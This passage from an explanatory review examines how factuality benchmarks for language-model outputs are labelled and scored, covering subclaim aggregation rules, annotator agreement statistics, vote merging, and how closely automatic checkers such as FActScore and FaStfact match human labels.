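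Wanner and colleagues leave open where numerical weights should come from, but expect that they would have to reflect what users care about. One option, described in *MAD-Fact* (2025), is to have several models answer the same question and weight each fact by the number of answers that mention it. Nenkova and Passonneau's method applied the same principle to summaries by human writers. Counting mentions is easy and consistent, but it measures what models tend to write about rather than what a particular user needs. It could also give a popular misconception a high weight. For most purposes, it seems better to mark a few vital subclaims and publish their results separately than to put a precise-looking weight on every detail.

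### How labelling errors add up

So far we have treated the labels as correct. In practice, annotators and automatic checkers make mistakes, and the combining rule determines how much those mistakes harm the overall verdict. If each label has a 95% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, five labels will all be right 77% of the time (0.95⁵), ten labels 60% of the time, and 30 labels 21% of the time.

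Under the conjunctive rule, this means a claim with five supported subclaims has a 23% chance of failing by mistake. The opposite error is much rarer. A claim with four supported subclaims and one unsupported passes only if the annotator misses the unsupported one and gets the other four right, which happens about 4% of the time. Labelling mistakes therefore make texts look worse under this rule, and the effect grows with length. A majority vote of several annotators makes each label more reliable, but can't remove mistakes that they all make.

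Precision is much less sensitive to labeling errors. With the same 95% accuracy, a response whose true precision is 90% would score 86% on average, because out of every 100 subclaims, about 4.5 supported ones would be marked unsupported and 0.5 unsupported ones would be marked supported. This four-point bias is noticeable, but it doesn't make a good response fail.

Kamoi and colleagues had this problem when they combined a model's scores for individual subclaims into a score for the whole claim. They found that taking the lowest score, the natural way to apply the conjunctive rule, was too sensitive to mistakes by the model or the splitter. They used the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down strongly but don't completely determine. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the minimum is 0.1, the harmonic mean is about 0.25 and the ordinary mean is about 0.63.

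### Do people apply the conjunctive rule?

Many benchmarks contain one human label for each summary or answer as a whole. Their designers usually define a text as faithful only if the source supports everything in it, but annotators might not follow that definition. Someone who reads an eight-sentence summary with one small error might accept it as good enough or miss the error.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, argue that people tend to accept texts that are mostly right. To test this without human labels for individual sentences, they used five freely available language models as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and three sizes of Qwen3. Each judge labelled every sentence of a summary 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. Zhang and colleagues then took the minimum and the mean of each summary's labels. The minimum is 1 only if every sentence is supported, as the conjunctive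 rule requires. The mean is the share of supported sentences. For a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67.

The test compares how strongly the human labels correlate with the minimum and with the mean. If people followed the conjunctive rule exactly and the judge made no mistakes, the minimum would always match the human label, for a correlation of 1. The mean would correlate less strongly because it gives partial credit to summaries that people rejected. So if the mean does as well as the minimum or better, either people aren't following the rule or the judge is making too many mistakes.

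To rule out the judge's mistakes as an explanation, Zhang and colleagues proved that the minimum must still perform best if the judge's error rate is below a threshold, which was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN, 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and 50% for DiverSumm and HaluEval. They then labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark themselves and estimated that the judge's error rates were between 10% and 29%, each below the threshold for its benchmark.

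The table gives the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B. It includes the maximum, which is 1 if at least one sentence is supported. Zhang and colleagues added the maximum as a check, and nobody proposes it as a definition of faithfulness.

| Benchmark | Texts | Minimum | Mean | Maximum | Judges for which the mean beat the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 3 of 5 |
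| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 5 of 5 |

Zhang and colleagues also looked for summaries that had a positive human label even though all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the positively labelled texts in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in AggreFact-Other. They checked a sample of 78 flagged sentences by hand and found that 61 were unsupported. One was an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news, which had ended up in a summary from the web page.

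### Why the mean might win anyway

The clearest result in the table, for HaluEval, doesn't measure agreement with human judgement, because no person labelled the texts. HaluEval counts 10,000 existing news summaries as faithful and adds 10,000 that ChatGPT was told to make unfaithful. Some of the existing summaries end with links or teasers for other articles, which the source doesn't support. These endings bring the minimum to 0 for a text counted as faithful, but lower the mean only a little.

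In two of the other benchmarks, many labels follow the conjunctive rule by construction. About a third of AggreFact-CNN (368 texts) comes from datasets in which annotators marked individual errors, and the benchmark's designers then classified any text with an error as unfaithful. Roughly half of DiverSumm (293 texts) has labels derived from sentence-by-sentence judgements, and a text is labelled positive only if most annotators found every sentence consistent. The annotators had no opportunity to average, so these texts would make a useful control group. If the mean does as well as the minimum on them too, something other than lenient annotators explains the result.

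The evidence that the judges are accurate enough is also weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They write that the 95% confidence interval for every error rate lies entirely below the threshold of 17.5%. But in their appendix, the upper ends of the intervals for AggreFact-CNN range from 22% to 26%, and three of the five intervals for AggreFact-Other also extend above the threshold. These benchmarks supplied only 82 and 28 usable sentences, so the intervals could hardly be narrower.

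A more basic problem is that the proof assumes that the sentences of a summary are independent, so that one unsupported sentence doesn't make another more likely. The labels in WiCE show how wrong this can be. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of the summaries are entirely supported and half entirely unsupported. Each has three sentences, the annotators follow the conjunctive rule perfectly, and the judge gets 15% of sentences wrong. The correlation with the human label is then about 0.66 for the minimum and 0.86 for the mean. The mean correlates better even though the annotators didn't average, because it smooths out the judge's mistakes and the minimum doesn't. Real summaries are less uniform, but any tendency in that direction lowers the error rate that the test can tolerate.

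AggreFact-Other seems close to the extreme case. When Zhang and colleagues labelled its sentences by hand, only about 4% of the texts contained both supported and unsupported sentences, whereas the judges found both in 47%. The 4% figure is uncertain because they left out 54% of the sentences as unclear or fragmentary. If hardly any texts are mixed, the minimum, mean and maximum of the true labels are nearly always the same, and differences between the correlations come mostly from the judges' mistakes.

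The results for the maximum suggest the same thing. Zhang and colleagues describe its correlations as consistently weaker, but on AggreFact-Other it beat the mean for two of the five judges. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the correlations were 0.07 for the minimum, 0.18 for the mean and 0.23 for the maximum. We would expect this pattern if the texts are uniform and the judge too often flags supported sentences, since false alarms then affect the maximum least. The pattern would also arise if annotators accepted a text whenever a single sentence was supported, but that is hard to believe.

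### The same test on subclaims

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test one level down, treating sentences as the whole and subclaims as the parts. People had labelled each sentence directly, so this version avoids the problem with constructed labels. It used 4,903 summary sentences from the TofuEval dataset and 5,367 from the MSumBench dataset. A language model split each sentence into about five subclaims using FActScore's prompt, and the same five judges labelled the subclaims.

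The mean had a higher correlation than the minimum for every judge on both datasets. With Qwen3-32B, the correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.34 for the minimum on TofuEval, and 0.28 and 0.20 on MSumBench. But a judge that checks five subclaims has five chances to make a mistake that sets the minimum to 0, and the splitter can add more mistakes. Kamoi and colleagues' experience with the minimum suggests that the mean would do better even if the annotators were strict.

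The hand-check suggests such mistakes were common. All five judges found an unsupported subclaim in 13.9% of the sentences with a positive human label in TofuEval, and in 9.8% of those in MSumBench. Zhang and colleagues examined ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed an error in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. So the judges were wrong about half the time even when all five agreed, and a single judge presumably raises false alarms more often.

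The nine confirmed cases are still errors that human annotators missed. One sentence reported that a resolution had passed with unanimous support, when the source says only that "the ayes have it". Another gave a resolution's number as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. If the samples are representative, about 5% of the sentences labelled as supported contain an error of this kind, though with ten cases per dataset the true figure could easily be half or double that.

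It is therefore fairly clear that labels for whole texts miss some local errors, but not that annotators average across subclaims. An annotator who overlooks a wrong digit has misapplied the conjunctive rule, while one who notices it and lets it pass is applying a different rule. In both cases, a checker that agrees closely with the human labels may be copying their leniency, as Zhang and colleagues warn, so high agreement doesn't prove that the checker is strict.

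The two explanations call for different remedies. Clearer instructions would help annotators who notice errors but forgive them, and labelling one subclaim at a time would help those who overlook errors. To find out which problem is more common, researchers could have one group label every subclaim in a set of texts and another group judge each text as a whole. They could then show the second group each unsupported subclaim in the texts it had accepted, and ask whether they had noticed it.

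## How far annotators agree

Two people who check the same subclaim against the same document sometimes choose different labels. To measure how often, researchers have several people label the same items and calculate how well the labels match. High agreement suggests that the guidelines lead different readers to the same verdict, but that verdict can still be wrong, because two annotators can both overlook an incorrect digit or both decide to excuse it.

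### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label, depends heavily on how common each label is. Two annotators who mark everything as supported without reading it will agree every time, and their failure to read may go unnoticed if nearly everything is in fact supported.

Cohen's kappa (κ) takes out the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

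A is the raw agreement, and E is the agreement to expect if each annotator had kept their own share of each label but assigned the labels at random. To calculate E, one multiplies the two annotators' shares for each label and adds the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that two annotators label the same 100 subclaims. Each marks 90 as supported, and they agree on 90.

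| | Second annotator: supported | Second annotator: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: supported | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First annotator: not supported | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. This low figure reflects real disagreement about which subclaims are unsupported. Each annotator marked ten, but only five were the same. If both had used each label half the time, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

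Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D / C

D is the share of label pairs on the same item that differ, and C is the share that differ among pairs drawn at random from all the labels in the dataset. In the example, D is 10% and C is about 18%, so alpha is 0.45. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped items. Fleiss' kappa also works with three or more annotators.

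Correcting for chance can reverse a comparison of agreement rates. For their Japanese dataset, Masano and colleagues had two people label every pair of a claim and a retrieved text. The two chose the same label for 69.5% of pairs in the part built from a question-answering dataset and 74.1% in the part built from chatbot conversations. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.48 for the first part and 0.34 for the second. More than three quarters of the labels in the chatbot part were "not enough information", so chance alone would produce 61% agreement there, compared with 42% in the other part.

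For the same reason, FActScore's agreement figures can't be compared directly with WiCE's. FActScore reports raw agreement of 96% on InstructGPT's biographies, 90% on ChatGPT's and 88% on PerplexityAI's, while WiCE reports an alpha of 0.62. If FActScore's annotators used the labels in the proportions published for each system, their kappas would be about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. WiCE's alpha corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 78% between any two workers. Agreement is still higher in FActScore, but for PerplexityAI's biographies the gap is much smaller than 88% and 0.62 suggest. FActScore's figures also come from only a tenth of its data, or the biographies of about 18 people.

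### Agreement in seven studies

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) tests a method for tracing unsupported statements in texts that a model writes in several steps. For one of its two datasets, five people checked claims from answers about the news, usually against nine or ten articles. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) studies a training technique that limits how much a model can learn from any single text. Graduate students checked articles written by models trained with and without it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media.

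| Study | Unit | Labels | Annotators per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Subclaims from biographies | 3, including "irrelevant" | 2 freelance fact-checkers | Raw: 96%, 90%, 88% |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Subclaims from Wikipedia sentences | 3, including partial support | 5 crowd workers | Alpha: 0.62 |
| Cattan and colleagues | Question-answer pairs from summaries, biographies and search answers | 2 | 3 trained crowd workers | Fleiss' kappa: 0.72, 0.78, 0.67 |
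| Metropolitansky and Larson | Claims from answers about the news | 5 | 4 freelancers and an author | Alpha: 0.49 |
| Masano and colleagues | Pairs of a claim and a retrieved text | 6, plus "not understandable" | 2 | Cohen's kappa: 0.48, 0.34 |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Subclaims from encyclopedia-style articles | Support, judged separately from truth | 2 graduate students | Cohen's kappa: 0.57, 0.73 |
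| Niwa and colleagues | Claims from answers to questions | 3, plus 2 for claims nobody can judge | Original label and 2 new annotators, for 50 claims | Raw: 94% |

The studies in the table set different tasks, so their figures don't rank how carefully people worked. The lowest figures come from the study with the most labels, two of which require annotators to decide how large an inference to accept. The 94% is for an easier task than the original one, because the two new annotators received the passage behind the original judgement and had to assess the evidence but not find it. With only 50 claims, the underlying rate could also be anywhere from about 84% to 98%.

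Cattan and colleagues believe their agreement is high because each question-answer pair contains a single relation. They contrast their result with earlier work, which reported kappas of 0.58 for whole sentences and 0.35 for individual words. Small units probably do help, but the earlier projects also used different annotators, texts and instructions. The procedure may also raise the figure, because when annotators make the easy decision that an answer isn't mentioned in the source, that one decision can produce several matching labels. A proper test would have the same people label the same texts in large and small units.

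Agreement can vary greatly with the text being judged. In the study by Ramesh and colleagues, the task and the pool of five students stayed the same, but kappa for support was 0.57 on text from the ordinary model and 0.73 on text from the model with privacy protection. The second model's articles contained fewer supported statements. Perhaps its errors were plainer inventions, which are easier to agree on than near misses, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

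### Mistakes and reasonable differences

Min and colleagues looked at why their annotators disagreed and sorted the cases by cause. The examples in the table come from PerplexityAI's biographies.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different interpretations | 21% | Gerhard Fischer "is an inventor": the title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, but he commercialised the metal detector and did not invent it |
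| Subjective statement | 21% | Chadwick Boseman "became an African American pioneer", which is a journalist's opinion |
| Mistake by an annotator | 21% | Jack Leach bats left-handed: the information is in a table on the England cricket team's page |
| Likely but unstated | 16% | Leach "has since become" a member of the England Test team: he is a member, but it is unclear since when |
| Strictness | 11% | A cricketer made his Test debut in March 2018: Wikipedia dates his call-up to 16 March but describes the debut without a date |
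| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See in 2009 according to the text, but in 2008 according to a table |
| Two people with similar names | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |

These percentages exactly match 19 cases split 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. If that was the sample, a single case moves a category by about five points, and the table is a better guide to the kinds of disagreement than to how often each occurs.

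Min and colleagues conclude that about 70% of the disagreements arose because the right label was debatable. Annotators disagreed on about 9% of subclaims, so the right label would be debatable for roughly 6% of all subclaims. That rate is low, but Min and colleagues deliberately chose biographies because they are an easy subject. A dataset of film reviews or political commentary would presumably contain many more statements like the one about Boseman, unless its designers removed opinions first.

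Mistakes and reasonable differences between annotators need different remedies. An annotator who missed the table on the cricket team's page will probably change the label once somebody points to it, so more time or a second reader helps. Two annotators who have both read the article on Gerhard Fischer may still disagree about whether he was an inventor, because they disagree about what the word means. Settling that requires a rule in the guidelines, such as one on whether a profession in an article's title is enough.

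Wang and colleagues in effect applied this test to every item, since their annotators worked in pairs and discussed each difference. Discussion should remove most simple mistakes, but it can also hide reasonable disagreements, because the more stubborn or senior partner may prevail. Publishing the labels from before discussion would show how often annotators changed their minds.

Annotators can also disagree because the evidence is in poor condition. Masano and colleagues found retrieved passages that began in the middle of a word, such as "-uglena" where the claim was about *Euglena*, a single-celled organism. In others, it was unclear how one paragraph related to the next. Annotators also differed over how much missing information they could fill in themselves. One passage mentioned the Rust Belt, an industrial region of the United States, and listed several states with car and steel factories,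 but didn't identify those states as part of the region. An annotator who made that connection would mark the claim about the region's car industry as supported by inference, and one who didn't would choose "not enough information".

Their figures also show how much disagreement a fine distinction can create, in this case between explicit and inferred support. In the question-answering part, the first annotator marked 1,672 pairs as supported by inference. The second gave the same label to only 361 of them (22%) and marked another 833 as explicitly supported. Merging explicit and inferred support into one category, and everything else into another, raises kappa from 0.48 to 0.66.

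In the chatbot part, merging the same labels raises kappa only from 0.34 to 0.45, so the annotators often disagreed about whether there was full support at all. The first set of labels has 3,163 pairs with explicit or inferred support, 50% more than the 2,106 in the second set. A gap this large suggests that the annotators applied different standards more than that they made random mistakes, which would tend to cancel out.

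Annotators often know which of their labels are doubtful. Metropolitansky and Larson gave theirs a column for reporting uncertainty and told them there was no penalty for using it. Alpha was 0.68 for the 56% of claims where no annotator reported uncertainty, and 0.38 for the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson cite a similar difference in AmbiFC, a dataset that Glockner and colleagues published in 2024, where alpha was 0.55 for the more certain cases and 0.21 for the others. Asking annotators about uncertainty takes little effort and identifies the cases where a single label is least trustworthy.

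### Turning several labels into one

Most users want one label per subclaim, so dataset designers need a rule for merging annotators' votes. A majority vote works well against random mistakes. If there are two labels and each of five annotators independently has an 85% chance of choosing the right one, the majority will be right 97% of the time.

A majority vote helps much less when a subclaim is debatable. Suppose 60% of competent readers would call a subclaim supported and 40% would not. A panel of five will label it "supported" about 68% of the time, so if one panel chooses that label, a new panel from the same pool has nearly a one-in-three chance of choosing the opposite. The published dataset would contain only one label, with no sign that the subclaim was debatable.

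With three labels, a vote can also end without a majority. In WiCE's development and test sets, this happens only when the five workers split two, two and one. When partial support and no support tied, Kamoi and colleagues chose partial support, which is reasonable because the fifth vote must have been for full support and partial support is the middle label. They removed the subclaim when full support tied with either of the other labels.

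One could settle those cases in the same way. With the five votes ordered from no support to full support, the middle vote is for partial support in every two-two-one split. The simpler question of whether the source fully supports the removed subclaims also has a clear answer, since three of the five workers thought it didn't.

Masano and colleagues gave disputed pairs to a third annotator, who could see both earlier judgements. About 28% of all the labels in the dataset needed this step. In the question-answering part, the first two annotators chose full, explicit support for 3,103 and 3,255 pairs and agreed on 2,004. The final data contains 3,983 pairs with this label, more than either of the first two chose, and about half of them come from the third annotator's decisions.

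Niwa and colleagues have three annotators judge each claim. One verdict of "supported" or "refuted" overrides two of "not enough information", because the annotator who gave it had to record a passage. A majority vote decides only between "supported" and "refuted". It is hard to show that no evidence exists, and two annotators who found nothing haven't shown that the third's passage is irrelevant.

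How well this works depends on which mistakes annotators make. The table uses invented error rates to compare the two rules for three annotators who work independently.

| Situation | Majority vote | A verdict with evidence outranks silence |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence exists, and each annotator has a 70% chance of finding it | Correct 78% of the time | Correct 97% of the time |
| No good evidence exists, and each annotator has a 5% chance of accepting a passage that proves nothing | Wrong 1% of the time | Wrong 14% of the time |

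The rule therefore works best for long or numerous documents, where annotators mostly err by missing evidence. For a short text that everyone has read in full, a majority vote is safer, because an annotator who is alone in answering "supported" is more likely to be lenient than to have found something the others missed. A compromise is to show the other two annotators the passage the lone annotator relied on and let them vote again.

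Niwa and colleagues report that their automatic rules settled 98% of the labels for support and refutation, and that two more annotators discussed the rest. The 98% includes every claim on which one annotator overruled two others, so it doesn't measure agreement.

Metropolitansky and Larson used the majority label for 81% of their 560 claims and an author's label for the other 19%. The freelancers hadn't received the articles required for about 13% of the claims, which probably explains most of these cases. In the rest, there was no majority, or the authors decided that the annotators had misapplied the instructions or missed evidence. The corrections may well be right, but an outside adjudicator would have been better, because these labels were used to test a method that the person correcting them had helped design.

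### What removing disputed cases does to a dataset

Removing the subclaims that annotators disagree on makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the task look easier than it is. Someone could delete all ten disputed subclaims from the 100 in the worked example and report perfect agreement, even though neither annotator had changed a judgment.

Metropolitansky and Larson's data give an idea of how much measured agreement rises when uncertain claims are excluded. They report an alpha of 0.49 for all the claims whose label they could settle. Alpha would have been 0.68 if they had included only the claims about which no annotator reported uncertainty, with the same annotators, guidelines and documents.

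Kamoi and colleagues dropped a claim from WiCE whenever one of its subclaims lacked a usable majority, which removed 12.5% of the development claims (about 50) and left 349. They describe the disputed subclaims as "quite subjective", which is probably true of many. But all of them lie near the boundary of full support, with the workers split three to two, and a checker in real use would have to decide such cases too.

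Removing the 50 or so claims also raises the share of supported claims from about 29% to 33%. None of them could have counted as supported, since each contains a subclaim that most workers considered less than fully supported.

The same cleaning also raises figures for human performance. Kamoi and colleagues labelled 50 claims from the test set themselves, and their decisions on whether a subclaim was supported matched the crowd's final labels 94.4% of the time. This suggests the dataset's labels are reliable, but the comparison leaves out the subclaims on which the crowd was most divided. The same score would be harder for a person or a model to reach on a fresh, unfiltered sample.

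Wang and colleagues removed 16 answers during annotation, but only one because annotators strongly disagreed. Most of the others were unsuitable for fact-checking, such as step-by-step instructions or a riddle.

Benchmarks would be more informative if they kept disputed subclaims, marked them as disputed and published every annotator's vote. Metropolitansky and Larson similarly suggest that future work could include a distribution of labels alongside the single label. Users could then filter out the disputed subclaims or use them to test how a checker handles hard cases. Published votes would also help people find plain errors in the labels, some of which have surfaced only years after a benchmark came into use.

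### Training, time and pay

The studies above measured how agreement varies with the text and with annotators' own uncertainty, and Masano and colleagues' published votes show the effect of merging labels. But the agreement figures in the table can't isolate the effects of training, tests or pay, because the projects also differ in nearly everything else.

Qualification tests seem likely to raise agreement because they filter out both careless readers and careful readers who disagree with the researchers about what counts as support. The people who remain will agree with each other more than competent readers in general would. Metropolitansky and Larson had candidates label 42 claims and compared the results with their own labels. Six people completed the test, and the four who met the standard stayed on. Kamoi and colleagues used only three examples for their test, chosen to be difficult.

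Feedback during the work probably has a similar double effect. Metropolitansky and Larson gave detailed comments after the test and again after the first batch of questions. Cattan and colleagues trained their crowd workers with slides and kept sending them personal feedback. Even so, Metropolitansky and Larson report an alpha of 0.49, while Cattan and colleagues report kappas of around 0.7. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators had to search about ten news articles for evidence on a whole claim, and the difficulty of that task may outweigh any benefit from the training. Comparing agreement before and after a round of feedback would be an easy way to measure what it adds.

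Machine suggestions save a lot of time. Wang and colleagues estimate that a 120-word answer took about an hour and a half to annotate without their software, which retrieved evidence and suggested subclaims, and that answers of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes with it. The estimates don't come from a controlled test. The slower figure comes from an early trial in which annotators typed everything into a file by hand, so part of the saving is due to having buttons to click rather than to the suggestions.

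Annotators who start from a model's suggestions may accept subclaims they would not have come up with themselves. In 211 of 277 sentences, Wang and colleagues' annotators had the same number of subclaims as ChatGPT had suggested, and the wording overlapped by 88%. Wang and colleagues take this as strong agreement between people and the model. But the annotators had started from ChatGPT's list, so some of the similarity may be there only because they left it unchanged. Annotators who receive the same suggestions will also tend to agree with each other. People don't always defer to the model, since the annotators who revised InstructGPT's splits for FActScore made frequent changes. Researchers could measure the effect by giving half of the annotators no suggestions.

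Neither project suggested the support labels themselves. Suggesting them would save even more time but be much riskier, because an annotator who sees "supported" beside a subclaim may look for confirmation and stop at the first sentence that seems to provide it.

Agreement doesn't simply rise with pay. Per label, Niwa and colleagues paid a professional annotation company about $2.50, and Kamoi and colleagues paid crowd workers about 25 cents. Min and colleagues paid only 10 to 15 cents per label but report some of the best agreement, and their hourly rate was the highest for which there is a clear figure. Much of the difference comes from the task. A fact-checker who has read one person's Wikipedia page can use it for dozens of subclaims, so Min and colleagues had annotators judge three biographies of the same person in a row. Niwa and colleagues' annotators had up to ten web pages to inspect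 for every claim.

How annotators are paid may matter as much as the amount. Kamoi and colleagues aimed for $15 an hour, but the work took longer than they expected and the median worker earned about $9. With a fixed price per claim, a worker who reads all 120 evidence sentences earns less per hour than one who skims them. This gives workers a reason to stop searching early, which would especially produce false "not supported" verdicts. WiCE's figures don't show that this happened, but researchers could check by comparing the time spent on each claim with how often the worker's labels differed from the majority.

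## Whether a model can do the labelling

Human checking costs about $4 per biography, so it would have cost $26,000 for the 6,500 texts that Min and colleagues later scored. They instead used an automatic checker, a model that assigns the support labels. Whether its labels are good enough depends on what they are used for and how their quality is measured.

### Split, retrieve, judge, count

Most checkers work in four steps. A language model splits the response into subclaims. A search program looks for passages relevant to each one, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the web. A model reads the subclaim with those passages and picks a label. The checker then computes factual precision, the share of subclaims labelled as supported. Mistakes in early steps affect later ones, so if the search misses the right passage, even a model that judges the passages perfectly will mark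 a supported subclaim as unsupported.

Researchers can compare a checker's labels with human labels one by one or compare only the totals, and the two methods can give very different results. Of the four subclaims about the invented Harlow Street footbridge, only the designer and the opening date are fully supported. Suppose a checker rejects the designer because the sentence about the design doesn't name the bridge, and accepts "the city's first reinforced-concrete bridge" because the passage mentions reinforced concrete. Half of its labels are wrong, but its estimate of factual precision, 50%, is still exactly right.

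The same thing happens on a larger scale. If a checker rejects a share *m* of the supported subclaims and accepts a share *a* of the unsupported ones, a text with true precision *p* gets this estimate:

estimate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

The table applies the formula to a checker that wrongly rejects 20% of supported subclaims and wrongly accepts 30% of unsupported ones.

| True precision | Wrongly rejected, per 100 subclaims | Wrongly accepted, per 100 subclaims | Estimated precision |
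|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 3 | 75% |
| 60% | 12 | 12 | 60% |
| 30% | 6 | 21 | 45% |

In the middle row the errors cancel, so the estimate is exactly right even though 24 of the 100 labels are wrong. For the better and the worse text, the same checker's estimates are off by 15 points. It still ranks the three texts correctly, but the differences between its estimates are half the true differences.

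Scoring a model label by label has the same weakness as raw agreement between annotators, because a common label inflates the score. Researchers therefore often report F1. For a given label, F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the items that received the label should have it, and how many of the items that should have it received it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

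### FActScore's estimator

In 2023, Min and colleagues tested their checker on the biographies that people had already labelled. For the judging step, they tried ChatGPT and a small open model, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The simplest variant gives the model only the subclaim and the question "True or False?". Another adds passages from Wikipedia. A further test hides each token of the subclaim in turn, estimates how likely the hidden token is, and accepts the subclaim if the average likelihood is high enough. The strictest variant accepts a subclaim only if the model judges it true using the passages and it also passes the hidden-token test.

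| Source of the labels | InstructGPT's score | ChatGPT's score | PerplexityAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Random labels | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaMA, no passages | 49.6% | 50.5% | 36.8% |
| LLaMA with passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| LLaMA with passages and word test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
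| ChatGPT with passages and word test | 37.3% | 53.6% | 62.8% |

A labeller can estimate the overall score closely without identifying which subclaims are supported. The random labels miss InstructGPT's score by 7.5 points and ChatGPT's by 8.3, while LLaMA with Wikipedia passages misses them by 14 and 17, but random labels are no help in deciding which statements in a biography to trust. ChatGPT without passages accepted 90% of the subclaims in its own biographies, whereas people had found 58% supported, so a model's memory is a poor substitute for the document.

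Min and colleagues report an error below 2%. Some variant comes that close to the human scores for each of the three systems, but no single variant does so for all of them. LLaMA with the word test is within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but almost 10 points too low for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT with passages is within a point for PerplexityAI but 5 to 7 points too high for the others. Choosing the right variant requires the human scores, which somebody testing a new model doesn't have.

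ChatGPT also labelled individual subclaims more accurately, even where its totals were worse. Most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported subclaims, so they added up in the total. LLaMA's mistakes with the word test were split more evenly between accepting unsupported subclaims and rejecting supported ones, so they cancelled out.

Min and colleagues recommend running the two best variants on a new model and reporting how well their scores correlate. The correlation was 0.99 across 13 sources of biographies, but scores that correlate closely can still differ in level. GPT-4 scored 73% with one variant and 60% with the other.

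### Close totals from different checkers

Later work shows that a checker can estimate average precision well while mislabelling many subclaims. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, ran a FActScore-style checker based on Llama 3.1 70B on 157 of ChatGPT's labelled biographies. The checker put average precision at 59%, close to the true 62%, but its F1 was only 0.73. An average biography had 31 subclaims, of which 20 were supported and the checker accepted 19. Together with the F1, this implies roughly five wrong acceptances and six wrong rejections per biography, or about a third of all labels. For a single biography, its precision estimate was off by 16 percentage points on average.

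Their own method has a model compare each subclaim with every passage retrieved for the whole biography and estimate the probability that the passage supports or contradicts it. A statistical model then combines these probabilities. F1 rose to 0.83, which implies that only about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The average estimate barely reflects this improvement, rising only from 59% to 60%. The method takes much more computation, though. With up to three passages per subclaim, 31 subclaims can require almost 2,900 comparisons, while the simpler checker makes 31 judgements.

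Errors can cancel between kinds of text as well as within one kind. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared its checker with human annotation of 400 long answers from four models. Its score combines factual precision with how close the number of supported claims is to the number of claims the annotators said the checker should have extracted.

| Source of the questions | Score from human labels | Score from FaStfact | Difference |
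|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's biographies | 0.522 | 0.677 | +0.155 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 0.802 | 0.776 | −0.026 |
| LongFact, on concepts and objects | 0.833 | 0.808 | −0.025 |
| ExpertQA, on specialist subjects | 0.901 | 0.858 | −0.043 |
| HelloBench, with essays and advice | 0.889 | 0.774 | −0.115 |
| All 400 answers | 0.792 | 0.780 | −0.012 |

The overall difference of 0.012 is the smallest among the five checkers that Wan and colleagues compared. But the difference for any one kind of question is typically about 0.07, in either direction. The scores are much too high for biographies and much too low for essays.

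Human annotators agreed with FaStfact's labels on 93% of claims, and on 87.5% in the biographies. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because the ten annotators were correcting FaStfact's output. This also affects the comparison with rival checkers, in which FaStfact's claim counts were closest to the human counts, because the human lists began as FaStfact's lists.

FaStfact saves money by letting a model label a claim from memory, without a search, when the model is confident enough. Such a label records only the model's judgement that the claim is true, with no document to support it. For the remaining claims, FaStfact retrieves whole web pages, which average about 7,000 words, whereas earlier checkers used search-result snippets of about 24 words.

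One of the paper's examples shows the benefit of using full pages, and also that a correct label doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. The snippets weren't enough to check a claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015, but a full page had a table of yearly sales. FaStfact labelled the claim refuted, as the human annotators had. Its reason was that growth varied from 59% in one year to 14% in another, which would refute any average growth rate, including the correct one. A better reason is that sales rose from 297 million to 1,424 million, or about 37% a year.

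### When the human label is wrong

All these comparisons treat the human labels as correct. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested that assumption on items from 14 published benchmarks, including WiCE. Each item pairs a statement with a document and is labelled as supported or not. They first used a model to discard items whose statements were too unclear to verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation," which removed about 42% of the items. They also removed statements copied nearly word for word from the document and balanced the two labels, which left 1,749 items.

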